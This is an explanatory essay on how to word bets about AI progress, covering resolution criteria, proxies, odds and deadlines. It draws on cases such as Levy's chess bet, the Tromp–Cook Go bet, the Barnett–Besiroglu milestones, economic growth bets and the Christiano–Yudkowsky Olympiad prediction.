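# Resolution criteria for long-horizon bets on AI progress

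## Bets on AI progress and the parts of their terms

A bet on AI progress is an agreement between two people or small groups who disagree about what artificial intelligence will be able to do by some future date. One party claims that a certain thing will happen by then, the other denies it, and whoever is wrong pays. Researchers were already betting on chess programs in the 1960s. The deadlines are often many years away, and in that time the technology and the tests change, and the parties may come to remember their agreement differently. The outcome therefore depends partly on how carefully they worded the terms, as well as on progress in AI.

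A forecast is looser than a bet, in which each side has a named opponent with a financial reason to check the outcome. Someone who writes that machines will probably translate novels by 2030 has given an adverb, or at best a probability, and risks only some reputation. A survey respondent who picks a year risks even less, because researchers pool the answer with other people's and hardly anyone goes back to check the individual.

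A prediction-market contract also has money behind it, but a trader buys a standard contract from whoever is selling, at a price that moves with the news, and can usually sell it before the end. Two people who bet with each other are bound to that opponent and to the odds they fixed on the first day. It is also hard to find someone to bet against. Since 2002, the Long Now Foundation has run Long Bets, a public registry for wagers of two years or more, where both sides must stake the same amount and the winnings go to charity. According to the essay *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the registry held 29 bets in early 2017 (among them Mitchell Kapor's and Ray Kurzweil's on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029) and about 207 predictions that no one had bet against. The essay identifies some 41 predictions that looked profitable to bet against, but few or none of the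 predictors accepted a bet.

### The parts of a bet

Suppose Ana thinks AI will soon translate novels as well as professionals do, and Ben thinks it won't. To turn this disagreement into a bet, they have to agree on seven things.

- The proposition is the statement about the world that one party says will prove true and the other denies. Here it is that AI translates novels as well as professional translators.
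- The resolution criterion is the observable condition that the parties agree will decide the bet. Nobody can observe "as well as professionals" directly, so Ana and Ben settle on this: a publisher they have named brings out a novel that an AI system translated and no human edited.
- The start date is the day from which events count, say 1 January 2027.
- The deadline is the last day on which an event can still count, say 31 December 2030.
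- The stakes are what each party pays on losing: $300 for Ana, $100 for Ben.
- The odds are the ratio of the two stakes, here 3 to 1.
- The arbiter is a person or panel whom the parties name in advance to settle disagreements about the outcome. Ana and Ben choose an editor they both trust.

The criterion already differs from the proposition. If the publisher refuses machine translations on principle, Ben wins the bet even though Ana may have been right about the technology. Ana wins if it prints a clumsy machine translation to save money, but Ben would have reason to object.

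The stakes determine how confident each party needs to be. Someone who wins with probability *p* has an expected gain of *p* times the other party's stake, minus (1 − *p*) times their own. Setting that to zero gives the break-even probability, the probability of winning at which the bet has zero expected gain for the party taking it:

break-even probability = own stake ÷ (own stake + other party's stake)

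For Ana this is 300 ÷ 400, or 75%. For Ben it is 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. The two figures always add up to 100%, so both people can expect to profit only if Ana puts the chance of the publisher's AI-translated novel above 75% and Ben puts it below. This is the chance that the criterion will be met, so Ana could be 90% sure that machine translation will be good enough and still have a bad bet if she thinks publishers are timid.

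The formula leaves out the cost of setting money aside, which bettors on Long Bets bear because they hand over their stakes at the start. The *Long Bets* essay calculates this cost for a fund that earns 3% a year when the stock market would have earned 7%. An even-odds bettor then needs a probability of winning above ½ × (1.07 ÷ 1.03)^*t*, where *t* is the length of the bet in years. That comes to 54% for two years and 73% for ten, and beyond about 18 years even a certain win earns less than the stock market. Two people who only shake hands avoid this cost, but each has to trust the other to pay.

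### David Levy and the chess programs

In August 1968, at a party during a machine intelligence workshop in Edinburgh, the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI researchers of the day, replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who was earning £895 a year, thought this was nonsense and offered to bet £500. McCarthy took half the bet, and Donald Michie, who headed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, took the other half. Levy has told the story in a chapter by Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, and at greater length in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006).

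They shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978, and nobody wrote anything down. Over the next few years, Seymour Papert of MIT and the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki joined the bet for £250 each, and Michie raised his share from £250 to £500, bringing the total to £1,250.

For most of the decade Levy saw no point in a formal match because no program was good enough, he wrote in a passage reprinted in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The match that decided the bet took place at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto in 1978, against Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a large computer in Minneapolis. Levy nearly lost the first game but drew. He won the next two with slow plans that reached further ahead than the program could calculate. Then, feeling safe, he tried sharp tactical play to see what would happen, and lost the fourth. He went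 back to slow plans and won the fifth, which gave him the match by 3½ to 1½ with the sixth game unplayed.

The exact terms of Levy's bet are unclear. McCarthy's remark at the party was about whether a program *could* beat Levy, while Levy remembered agreeing that he would collect if no program *had* beaten him by the deadline. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *David Levy* describes the bet as one about a tournament match. Chess 4.7 did beat Levy in game four in Toronto, so he could have lost a bet on single games. In a letter of February 1979, which the wiki reprints, Levy dates the match to "last August and September", so it ended after the deadline he remembered. Because he won, nobody had reason to raise these questions. If he had lost the match in September, five people in two countries would have had to reconstruct a conversation from a party ten years earlier.

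Levy took more care over the terms of a smaller bet. In 1977 he wagered a case of Scotch against a case of vodka with Vladimir Arlazarov, who helped create the Soviet chess program Kaissa, over whether a computer could correctly play the ending of rook and pawn against rook. No single game can settle whether play is correct, so they named Yuri Averbakh, a renowned endgame expert and president of the Soviet chess federation, as arbiter. Levy lost the bet about a year later.

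McCarthy paid for the chess bet promptly and sent a letter with his cheque. He wrote that he did not mind losing because he had expected an *intelligent* program to beat Levy, whereas the strong programs of 1978 worked by brute force, examining enormous numbers of positions without much understanding of any of them. But under the terms as Levy recalled them, a brute-force win would also have earned McCarthy the money. The criterion he accepted depended only on chess results, although his proposition was about machine intelligence.

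Levy made a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, with the computing author Dan McCracken, and won it by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He then put up $1,000 towards a $5,000 prize for the first team whose program beat him in a match. Deep Thought's team won it in London in December 1989. The Spectator (1989) called the result a "crushing 4-0 victory", and Levy had predicted the score.

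### John Tromp, Darren Cook and the Go programs

In 1997 Darren Cook, a British software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1-dan, or shodan, the rank at which a Go player counts as a strong amateur. John Tromp, a Dutch researcher then ranked one level below that, wondered whether people would still be so optimistic with $1,000 at risk. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

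That one sentence was enough for thirteen years, but then they had to negotiate nearly everything else. The website computer-go.info published the arrangements as they changed. They cut the match from ten games to seven. They also raised each player's time from the planned 40 minutes to 90, because a human operator would have to carry each move between the board and the computer. Hardware was harder to agree on. Tromp's terms had allowed Cook any machine he could bring to the playing site, which by 2010 might have meant a cluster of computers. Cook took this to mean the sort of equipment a serious hobbyist keeps at home, and Tromp agreed that a limit of $5,000 was reasonable. In a later compromise, Cook would use a computer in the room for the first two games and could use a remote one over the internet for the other five. Ten days before the first game, he had still not chosen a program.

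Zen, the program that might have troubled Tromp most, did not play because its author chose not to enter it. It had reached 3-dan on KGS, an online Go server, and at that rating it should have beaten him. However, according to computer-go.info, Zen rarely met the same opponent more than twice there, so people had little chance to learn its weaknesses. Cook used David Fotland's Many Faces of Go instead, and Tromp won 4–0 at the London Open at the end of December 2010, as the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) confirms. Go players had mostly expected Tromp to win. In a forum poll titled *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters picked him and only 7 picked the computer.

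Tromp had also improved. He was a European 2-dan by the time of the match, so the bar that a program had to clear was higher than the one in Cook's survey. A program of exactly 1-dan strength could have existed in 2010, proving the optimists right, and still have lost the bet for Cook. The American Go E-Journal noted afterwards that the shodan question remained formally open. (Levy's bar moved in the same way: he earned the title of International Master the year after he shook hands with McCarthy.)

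In January 2012 Tromp played a rerun over the internet, this time against Zen. He lost three games to one, according to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012).

### What the two wins had shown

Levy and Tromp both won their bets as sceptics and later lost to a computer, Levy after about eleven years and Tromp after about one. From the scores alone, one would have guessed that Levy would lose sooner, since Tromp won every game of his match while Levy lost one and nearly lost another.

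The details of the matches explain much of this. Levy played the strongest program of 1978, judged it at least 200 rating points weaker than himself, and lost his one game while experimenting. His win was decent evidence that McCarthy had been too optimistic about the pace of progress. Judging by the matches he played, Levy would also have won a twenty-year bet. Tromp beat the program that Cook could get, but a stronger one did not play, so his 4–0 win is weak evidence about the state of computer Go in December 2010. Go programs were also improving quickly by then, after the introduction in 2006 of search methods that grew stronger as computers grew faster. If the deadline had been thirteen months later and Zen had played, Tromp would probably have lost.

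Neither of the later defeats quite repeated the original bet. Levy had not competed seriously for more than ten years when he played Deep Thought, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki, and Tromp's rerun was a shorter match played online under different conditions. Still, Levy thought Deep Thought was significantly stronger than he had been at his best, so lack of practice is a poor explanation for his loss.

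Levy's and Tromp's bets both had an unusual advantage because the rules of chess and Go determine who wins, and anyone can replay the moves. Even so, the terms of the bets left room for argument about single games, late matches, remote computers and absent programs. No such rules settle whether AI can reason or do a scientist's work, so people betting on those questions have to agree on what would confirm the claim, when it must happen, where the evidence may come from, and who decides if they disagree.

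## Choosing what counts as confirmation

Disagreements about AI usually start out too broad to bet on, such as whether AI will match human abilities within ten years. Bettors need a proxy, something measurable like a test score that stands in for the broader claim. A proxy can produce a false positive, where events satisfy it although the claim is false. McCarthy, for example, would have won his bet with Levy if a brute-force program had met its terms, even though he did not consider such a program intelligent. A proxy can also produce a false negative, where the claim is true but nothing satisfies the proxy, as when Ana's publisher refuses machine translations on principle.

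Most bets on AI rely on one of four kinds of proxy: a threshold on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI systems), a public demonstration, a list of tasks or an economic figure. Ana and Ben could have used any of these for their bet on translated novels, but each could have been met even if the claim they were betting on was false, or not met even if it was true.

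| Proxy | Possible criterion | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark threshold | An AI system scores above 90% on a standard translation test | The developer trained the system on the test passages | One reference answer in eight is wrong, so even a perfect translator falls short |
| Demonstration | A company publishes an AI translation that critics praise | The company made fifty and published the best | AI is good enough, but no company bothers with a whole novel |
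| Task list | AI manages four of six translation jobs | The four easiest jobs need little literary skill | AI translates novels well but fails at the sonnets on the list |
| Economic figure | Machines translate half of the foreign novels sold in a year | Publishers accept worse translations because they are cheap | Publishers distrust machines and keep paying people |

Benchmarks are the easiest of the four to check, but it's hard to judge a benchmark's difficulty without reading its questions. Demonstrations can match the claim more closely, but someone needs a reason to stage one. With a task list, a lot depends on how many items AI has to complete and whether it tends to master them at around the same time. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have bet on such a list.

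### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on the online forum LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI systems were only three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. Its author wanted the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds work on AI risk, to raise the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called the claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a person can, and people with short timelines expect it soon.)

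They offered even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. Alternatively, they would bet at 3 to 1 in their own favour that no more than one would occur by 1 January 2030. These were the milestones and the evidence they would accept:

- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects. A public document had to show that a model, or several models working together, averaged above 80.0% on every subject in the test.
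- A very large training run. An AI lab had to train a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent. Self-driving projects did not count. In a dispute, the opponent would name a training run and the parties would price it at the lowest rate among Google, Microsoft and Amazon, in 2022 dollars. For a run more than two years old, they would also adjust for falling computing prices, using either a credible estimate or 30% a year, whichever suited the opponent better.
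- MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. A model had to average above 90% without a calculator and without running any code.
- APPS, a set of programming problems. A model had to solve more than 80% of the competition-level ones, with one attempt at each, and its programs had to pass every test case.
- A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading contest for school students. The parties would use criteria that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already published, and it had to be clear that the model had not trained on the questions.
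- A dishwashing robot. It had to handle a full load with an ordinary dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet, in less than 120% of the time a person takes. Errors that could break a dish had to stay below 1%. A video or report counted only if it gave the malfunction rate and allowed viewers to time at least ten dishes, and pre-programmed movements were out. If the parties disagreed, they would email the first author of the work and ask.
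- Tesla's self-driving software. Tesla had to publish statistics that showed fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, over the range of roads and weather that people normally drive in. Mistakes that a human driver prevented still counted. A major mistake meant one that would otherwise cause a gross traffic violation, a collision, a failure to arrive or serious danger to life.

Barnett and Besiroglu also excluded results that broke a benchmark's rules or came from a model trained on some of its test examples.

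This was extremely careful drafting compared with Levy's handshake, but readers still found ways the criteria could be met without an advance in AI, or go unmet despite one. One reader imagined a huge, mostly dumb machine that would put dishes away with vibrating trays, an electromagnet for the cutlery and a vertical wind tunnel. It is debatable whether the rule against pre-programmed movements would exclude it. The same reader pointed out that AI might become good enough to do the dishes while the experts who could build the robot were busy with other things. Another asked why only Tesla counted, when Waymo or another company might succeed first.

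The exact wording of the other milestones mattered too. In March 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, a reader announced that the MMLU milestone had been met. Barnett asked whether OpenAI had published the score for every subject, since the overall average was not enough. Another reader thought a £900 million British government supercomputer might satisfy the $1 billion condition. Barnett answered that the money had to be spent on one training run, and a supercomputer does many jobs.

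Two people accepted the offer. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before either date.

### Barnett's second look

Barnett later reviewed the milestones and decided that nearly all of them were poor choices. He was surprised that so few people had wanted to bet against him, because anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen the problems.

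Barnett had overlooked how much a model can gain by guessing on MMLU. Each question has four options, so random answers score 25%, and a model that knew 73% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 80%. He concluded that a score of 80% would not even show high competence in a subject, and that scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years. One reader thought he was now being too harsh, because although experts scored about 90%, average human raters scored only about 35% and GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, about 45%. Both points seem fair, since a score of 80% was a big improvement on the models of 2020 but still weak evidence that dangerous AI was close.

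The trend in computation was against him too, because the amount labs used for their largest training runs had been doubling every six months. He found that another three and a half years at that pace, which is seven doublings or a factor of 128, would easily lose him the milestone.

The APPS milestone had a worse defect. DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, its programming system, showed that a program could pass all of a problem's test cases and still be wrong. A model could therefore have reached 80% without correctly solving 80% of the problems, even if the parties strictly enforced their rule about passing every test. Barnett had missed this when he drafted the terms.

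He had trusted descriptions of the MATH problems as difficult, but when he looked at the dataset, he estimated that about 80% needed only routine substitution and calculation. He and a reader had already disagreed about what a rapid gain on MATH meant for his timelines. He also came to suspect that Christiano had exaggerated how hard it is to win gold at the Olympiad, a point he credited to Daniel Paleka.

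The Tesla milestone puzzled him most. He remembered wanting a standard of roughly human-level driving, but most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the standard he had set was too low. He still thought he and Besiroglu were right about the dishwashing robot.

Barnett already expected to lose when he wrote this, so he had a motive to call the tests easy, because that would let him keep his broader view of AI. But the guessing rate and the faulty test cases don't depend on his motives, and he could have discovered the guessing rate in 2022 by reading a few questions. His opinion of the mathematics problems is more open to doubt because it relies on his own sense of what is routine.

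### Whether the offer answered the claim

Some readers objected that Barnett and Besiroglu were not betting against the claim they had set out to answer. The original post gave a probability of a little over 30%. To expect a profit from the 3-to-1 bet, an opponent had to put the chance of at least two milestones occurring above 75%. Someone could agree with the post and still turn down the bet, so refusing would not show insincerity.

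Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones much more than 30%. He had also offered even odds for 2026. He said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematical word problems.

But that is a further claim about the order in which abilities arrive, and not all of his opponents accepted it. One of them thought an AI could take over every country on earth without being able to load a dishwasher. The original poster had been imagining AI that was superb at writing software but not much better than existing systems at understanding the physical world. In that scenario, he thought AI was likely to meet the MMLU and APPS milestones and could plausibly meet the two mathematics ones. Barnett's reply works for the mathematics and programming tests,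 which both sides expected AI to pass before AGI, but it is much weaker for the robot and the car.

Other readers made nearly the opposite complaint. One wrote that if Barnett and Besiroglu would accept only even odds against this much progress by 2026, they had short timelines themselves. Barnett disagreed because he saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy. He even took the 2030 bet expecting to lose it, which could still be worth doing because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

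He chose benchmarks mainly because people with very different theories could agree on them. Some expect AI to improve itself so quickly that it will have almost no effect on the economy until it is extremely powerful. Others expect it to automate one kind of work after another over many years. An economic criterion would suit only the second group, but both groups expect benchmark scores to rise first.

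One reader suggested a criterion closer to the feared outcome of self-improvement, that at least one AI company has an AI writing "essential algorithms", but the parties would have to agree on what is essential. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay from early 2026, the writer recalls asking Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whether AI had written essentially all of its product Claude Cowork. Amodei said yes. One side of a bet could call that confirmation, and the other could say that an office assistant is not an essential algorithm.

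### What "two of seven" does to the odds

Barnett and Besiroglu lost if any two milestones occurred. The effect of this rule depends on whether the milestones tend to occur together.

Suppose that each of the seven has a 30% chance and that they are independent. The chance that none occurs is 0.7^7, or 8.2%, and the chance of exactly one is 7 × 0.3 × 0.7^6, or 24.7%. That leaves about 67% for two or more. If they are instead perfectly correlated, because a single breakthrough would achieve all seven and nothing else would achieve any, the chance of two or more is 30%.

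An opponent with the first set of beliefs should have accepted the even-odds bet, and one with the second should have refused it, even though both gave each milestone the same probability. Neither should have taken the 3-to-1 bet, which required a 75% chance of winning to break even.

Reality was presumably somewhere between these extremes. For example, there might be a 50% chance that AI progress is fast, giving each milestone a 50% chance, and a 50% chance that it is slow, giving each a 10% chance. Each milestone still has a 30% chance overall. If the milestones are independent given the pace of progress, the chance of two or more is about 94% with fast progress and 15% with slow progress, or about 54% overall. Such an opponent would have had only a slight advantage at even odds.

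The rule also meant that the hardest milestones barely improved Barnett and Besiroglu's chances of winning. The second milestone to be met decided the bet, so they could have been right about dishwashing robots and driverless Teslas and still have lost on two written tests. MMLU, MATH and APPS all measured what language models could do, so one good model might have met two of those milestones in the same week. Requiring at least one physical task would have been a fairer test of Barnett's view that AGI would bring such abilities with it.

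Requiring every item on a list creates the reverse problem. In 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer who doubts the grander claims about AI, offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet on economic conditions such as unemployment, wages and GDP. He preferred these to "AGI" because that term has no scientific definition, which lets people change what counts. The economist Kling points out in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer wins only if all of his conditions hold. If there were ten independent conditions, each 95% likely to hold, the chance of all ten holding would be about 60%. Kling thought deBoer was rash to include the condition that no single occupational category would lose half or more of its jobs. A small occupation could shrink that much for reasons that have little to do with AI.

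### The productivity bet

Economic figures have a clear advantage over test scores because government statisticians publish them for other purposes and an AI company cannot train a model on the answers. But many things besides AI affect these figures.

In 2020, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Robert Gordon of Northwestern made a $400 bet about American productivity, the amount the economy produces per hour of work. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, whatever the cause. The sentence they registered on Long Bets, which *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* reproduces, does not mention AI, although *Το μέλλον της εργασίας με A*, from the Cypriot news site Philenews, presents the bet as being about whether AI would raise productivity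 growth above that rate.

Gordon considered this a high bar because productivity growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. The bar looks lower over a longer period, since growth has averaged 2.1% since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Brynjolfsson could therefore win if productivity growth returned to roughly its postwar average.

He was ahead when Marketplace interviewed both men for *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), and he still is. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), official data from November 2026 show productivity growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. If that figure stands, about 1% a year from now on would be enough for him to win. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast for *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* was 66% in August 2026. That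 looks low, but only 14 people had contributed.

Brynjolfsson's lead in the bet is weak evidence about AI's effect. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Daniel Rock, a co-author of Brynjolfsson's, agrees that generative AI is too new to show up in the figures, but he credits older kinds of machine learning from the 2010s with the pickup. If Rock is right, Brynjolfsson deserves to win both the bet and the underlying argument about AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* raises another possibility, that much of the growth comes from building AI infrastructure rather than using AI.

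(Spending on AI and use of AI can also diverge in the other direction. Someone who expects an AI crash might define it as a sharp fall in AI companies' revenues. If share prices and investment in data centres then collapsed while customers kept paying for their subscriptions, that person would have been right about the crash and would lose the bet.)

Bettors who want a measure more closely tied to AI could compare industries. The think tank EIG does this by checking whether productivity growth has risen more in industries that use AI heavily, such as information and finance, than in those that use it little, such as mining and construction. This would remove some of the influence of the general economy, but the bettors would have to agree in advance which industries belong in each group.

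Brynjolfsson could also lose the bet even if he is right. He argues that a major technology at first depresses measured productivity, because firms spend years reorganising before they see the benefits, and he told Marketplace that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits. He expects AI to be faster, but if it is only somewhat faster, the gains could arrive in the 2030s and Gordon would win.

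The result also depends on which statistic is used. A San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder showed productivity growth of only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, according to *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. A single statistic can also change after publication. In January 2026, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page of the St. Louis Fed's data service, listed the productivity index for the third quarter of 2025 as 117.962. By August, the figure was 118.884. A 0.8% revision like this would shift average annual growth over ten years by about 0.08 percentage points. That matters only if the result is close, but the registered sentence doesn't specify which release of the data to use.

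### A bet on 15% growth

The parties to a newer bet addressed several of these problems in writing. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet a total of $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real US GDP per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old.

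The bettors measured growth from the peak so that a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then recovered to 103.5 within a year, it would have grown by 15% but would be only 3.5% above the peak. They also agreed to count only human beings in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. Counting AI systems would lower output per person and could hide a real explosion in growth. They named the exact government series, and if a result falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will use the government's third estimate for that quarter.

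Official statistics might miss a boom altogether. The economist Bryan Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, relies partly on gross world product, the combined output of all countries. In a note to the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky gives the example of AI systems that produce enormous quantities of goods for their own purposes. Their output might not count if they did not belong to any country.

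A threshold of 15% makes a false positive much less likely than in the productivity bet, since ordinary growth is far below it, but it makes a false negative more likely. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. They nevertheless think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable expectation. Moll could therefore win his bet even if AI becomes as capable as its keenest supporters predict.

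## Which dates count

Official statistics state the period they cover. GDP for the third quarter of 2030 will describe that quarter even though statisticians publish it later. It is harder to say when AI became able to do something. A company can train a model in summer, test it in autumn and tell nobody until spring, so a midwinter deadline would fall after the training and testing but before the announcement.

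The parties to a bet may need to distinguish five dates:

- The bet date is the day they make the agreement.
- The build date is the day the developers finish the system.
- The performance date is the day the system does the task.
- The publication date is the day outsiders can first read about it.
- The recognition date is the day the parties, or whoever they have chosen to decide, accept that the result counts.

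OpenAI reportedly finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 but didn't announce it until March 2023, an unusually long gap. For about seven months, few people outside the company knew how good the model was.

### Snapshot rules, any-time rules and feasibility clauses

Under a snapshot rule, only the state of AI on one named date matters. Scott Alexander's bet on AI-generated pictures, for example, used 1 June 2025. Under an any-time rule, one success at any point between the bet and the deadline is enough. MacAskill's bet on 15% growth uses this rule, so he can win on a single quarter even if a depression follows. With a snapshot at the end of 2033, he could lose because of the depression. AI abilities rarely disappear, so the two rules usually give the same result for bets on them.

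A feasibility clause counts a task as achieved if existing AI could do it, even if nobody has used AI for that task. This would help Ana if AI could translate novels well but no publisher had tried it. But she and Ben would have to agree on how much time and money the AI may use, and someone would have to judge what an untested system would have done.

Suppose Ana bets Ben that an AI system will average above 80% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test in Barnett and Besiroglu's offer. For simplicity, assume that GPT-4 is the only model able to score that high and that it could do so as soon as its training ended. Assume also that OpenAI first gave it the test in October 2022 and that Ben accepted the published score in April 2023 (both dates are invented). The table shows who wins if the bet covers calendar year 2022, and who wins if they make the bet on 1 December 2022 and it runs to the end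 of 2023.

| What has to happen | Bet runs from 1 January to 31 December 2022 | Bet runs from 1 December 2022 to 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers finish a system during the bet that can pass | Ana wins | Ben wins |
| A system passes for the first time during the bet | Ana wins | Ben wins |
| Someone publishes a passing score during the bet | Ben wins | Ana wins |
| Ben accepts a passing score during the bet | Ben wins | Ana wins |
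| Snapshot: on the last day, a published passing score exists | Ben wins | Ana wins |
| Snapshot with a feasibility clause: on the last day, some AI could pass | Ana wins | Ana wins |
| Any-time rule with a feasibility clause: at some moment during the bet, some AI could pass | Ana wins | Ana wins |

Ana would have had trouble collecting some of her wins in the 2022 column. On New Year's Eve neither she nor Ben would have known that GPT-4 existed, so she would have paid him and then had to ask for the money back in March. People who use a build date or a feasibility clause therefore need to agree on how long after the deadline they will accept new evidence. The later bet also needs the words "for the first time", because without them OpenAI could have repeated the test in January 2023 and won the bet for Ana.

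### Progress after the bet and facts about the present

Ben has a good argument for ignoring GPT-4 in the bet of December 2022. He was betting on how much progress AI would make from then on, and OpenAI had made the advances in GPT-4 at least three months earlier. If existing but unreleased systems count, he also risks betting against someone who has already used one. An OpenAI employee, for example, could have taken Ana's side that December at almost no risk.

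Ana could answer that neither of them knew about GPT-4, and that the forecast included guessing what companies had not yet announced. Ben said no because he thought AI was further from passing than it was. She could add that outsiders can rarely check a build date.

Whether Ana or Ben has the better argument depends on what they disagreed about. If they disagreed about the speed of research, they should count only systems that developers finish after the bet. If they disagreed about what the public would see by the end of 2023, they should use the publication date. If they wrote only that "an AI will pass by the end of 2023", Ana wins on the ordinary meaning of the words, and Ben should have asked for narrower wording.

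A bet about what is already true works differently. Suppose Ana had claimed in December 2022 that some AI could *already* pass. A model that Google finished in January 2023 would be irrelevant, however well it did. But OpenAI's announcement in March would help her, because it revealed that an AI had been able to pass since August. The deadline of such a bet only limits how long the two of them will wait for evidence about the past.

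John Tromp's match with Darren Cook left open whether a 1-dan Go program existed in 2010. Zen's victory over Tromp in January 2012 is only indirect evidence, since its author may have improved the program after 2010. Anyone who still has the 2010 version of Zen could get much closer to an answer by running it on a computer from that year.

### Two versions of the Olympiad prediction

In November 2021, Paul Christiano was debating the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. They looked for a concrete prediction on which they disagreed and found one in the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They staked their reputations as forecasters on it, but no money. Contestants at the Olympiad get three problems on each of two days, with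 four and a half hours per day to solve them.

Yudkowsky gave the challenge at least a 16% chance of success. He then noticed that its organisers wanted the AI's code to be public before the first day of the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the prediction fail even if AI was good enough. He therefore restated the prediction as a more than 16% chance of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025".

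In February 2022, Christiano (2022) published two predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* about an AI "built before the IMO" in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. He gave an 8% chance of winning gold and a 4% chance of solving the single hardest problem. He had earlier put gold by the end of 2025 below 4%, but settled on the new figures after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He summarized his disagreement with Yudkowsky as under 8% against over 16% for an AI made before the contest. He invited Yudkowsky to revise his number, and after emailing him treated it as a flat 16%.

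In effect, Christiano had agreed to four dates, one at each contest, and an AI's success on any of them would count against him. Yudkowsky had described a single date, 31 December 2025, with a feasibility clause. Any AI that satisfied Christiano's version would also satisfy Yudkowsky's, but a model built in October 2025 could satisfy only Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky's wording avoided foolish obstacles, but it also left out the conditions of the contest. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* pointed out that, without a time limit, a program that lists every theorem provable from the standard axioms of mathematics would eventually solve all the problems. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved four of the six problems, but took up to three days on some of them. Christiano avoided this difficulty by keeping the Grand Challenge's time limits.

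Manifold is a site where people trade on predictions with play money, and this market let anyone bet along with the two men. It would resolve YES if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In July 2024 its title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", although the description still quoted Christiano's phrase about an AI made before the contest. Traders argued about this for months. The market's creator thought Yudkowsky had deliberately moved the deadline from the contest to the end of the year, and told traders the later date would stand unless Yudkowsky objected.

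### The argument over the 2024 problems

Early in 2025, a trader named AdamK suggested giving OpenAI's new model o3-mini the problems from the 2024 Olympiad. If it earned gold within the time limit, and OpenAI confirmed the problems weren't in the model's training data, he wanted Christiano and Yudkowsky to declare the bet settled without waiting for July. He thought they had accepted tests of new models on the latest contest when they set the deadline at the end of 2025.

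Another trader, Eric Neyman, disagreed. He argued that if o3 won gold on the 2024 problems but no AI built before the 2025 contest won gold on the 2025 problems, the market should resolve NO, because o3 did not exist when the 2024 contest took place. A third trader added that a model trained after a contest might have the questions and answers in its training data (contamination) and could reproduce them.

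AdamK noted a precedent for his request, a Metaculus question on the programming olympiad that allowed this kind of test. A similar Metaculus question about informatics, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), resolved with a date of 3 February 2025, when no olympiad was under way.

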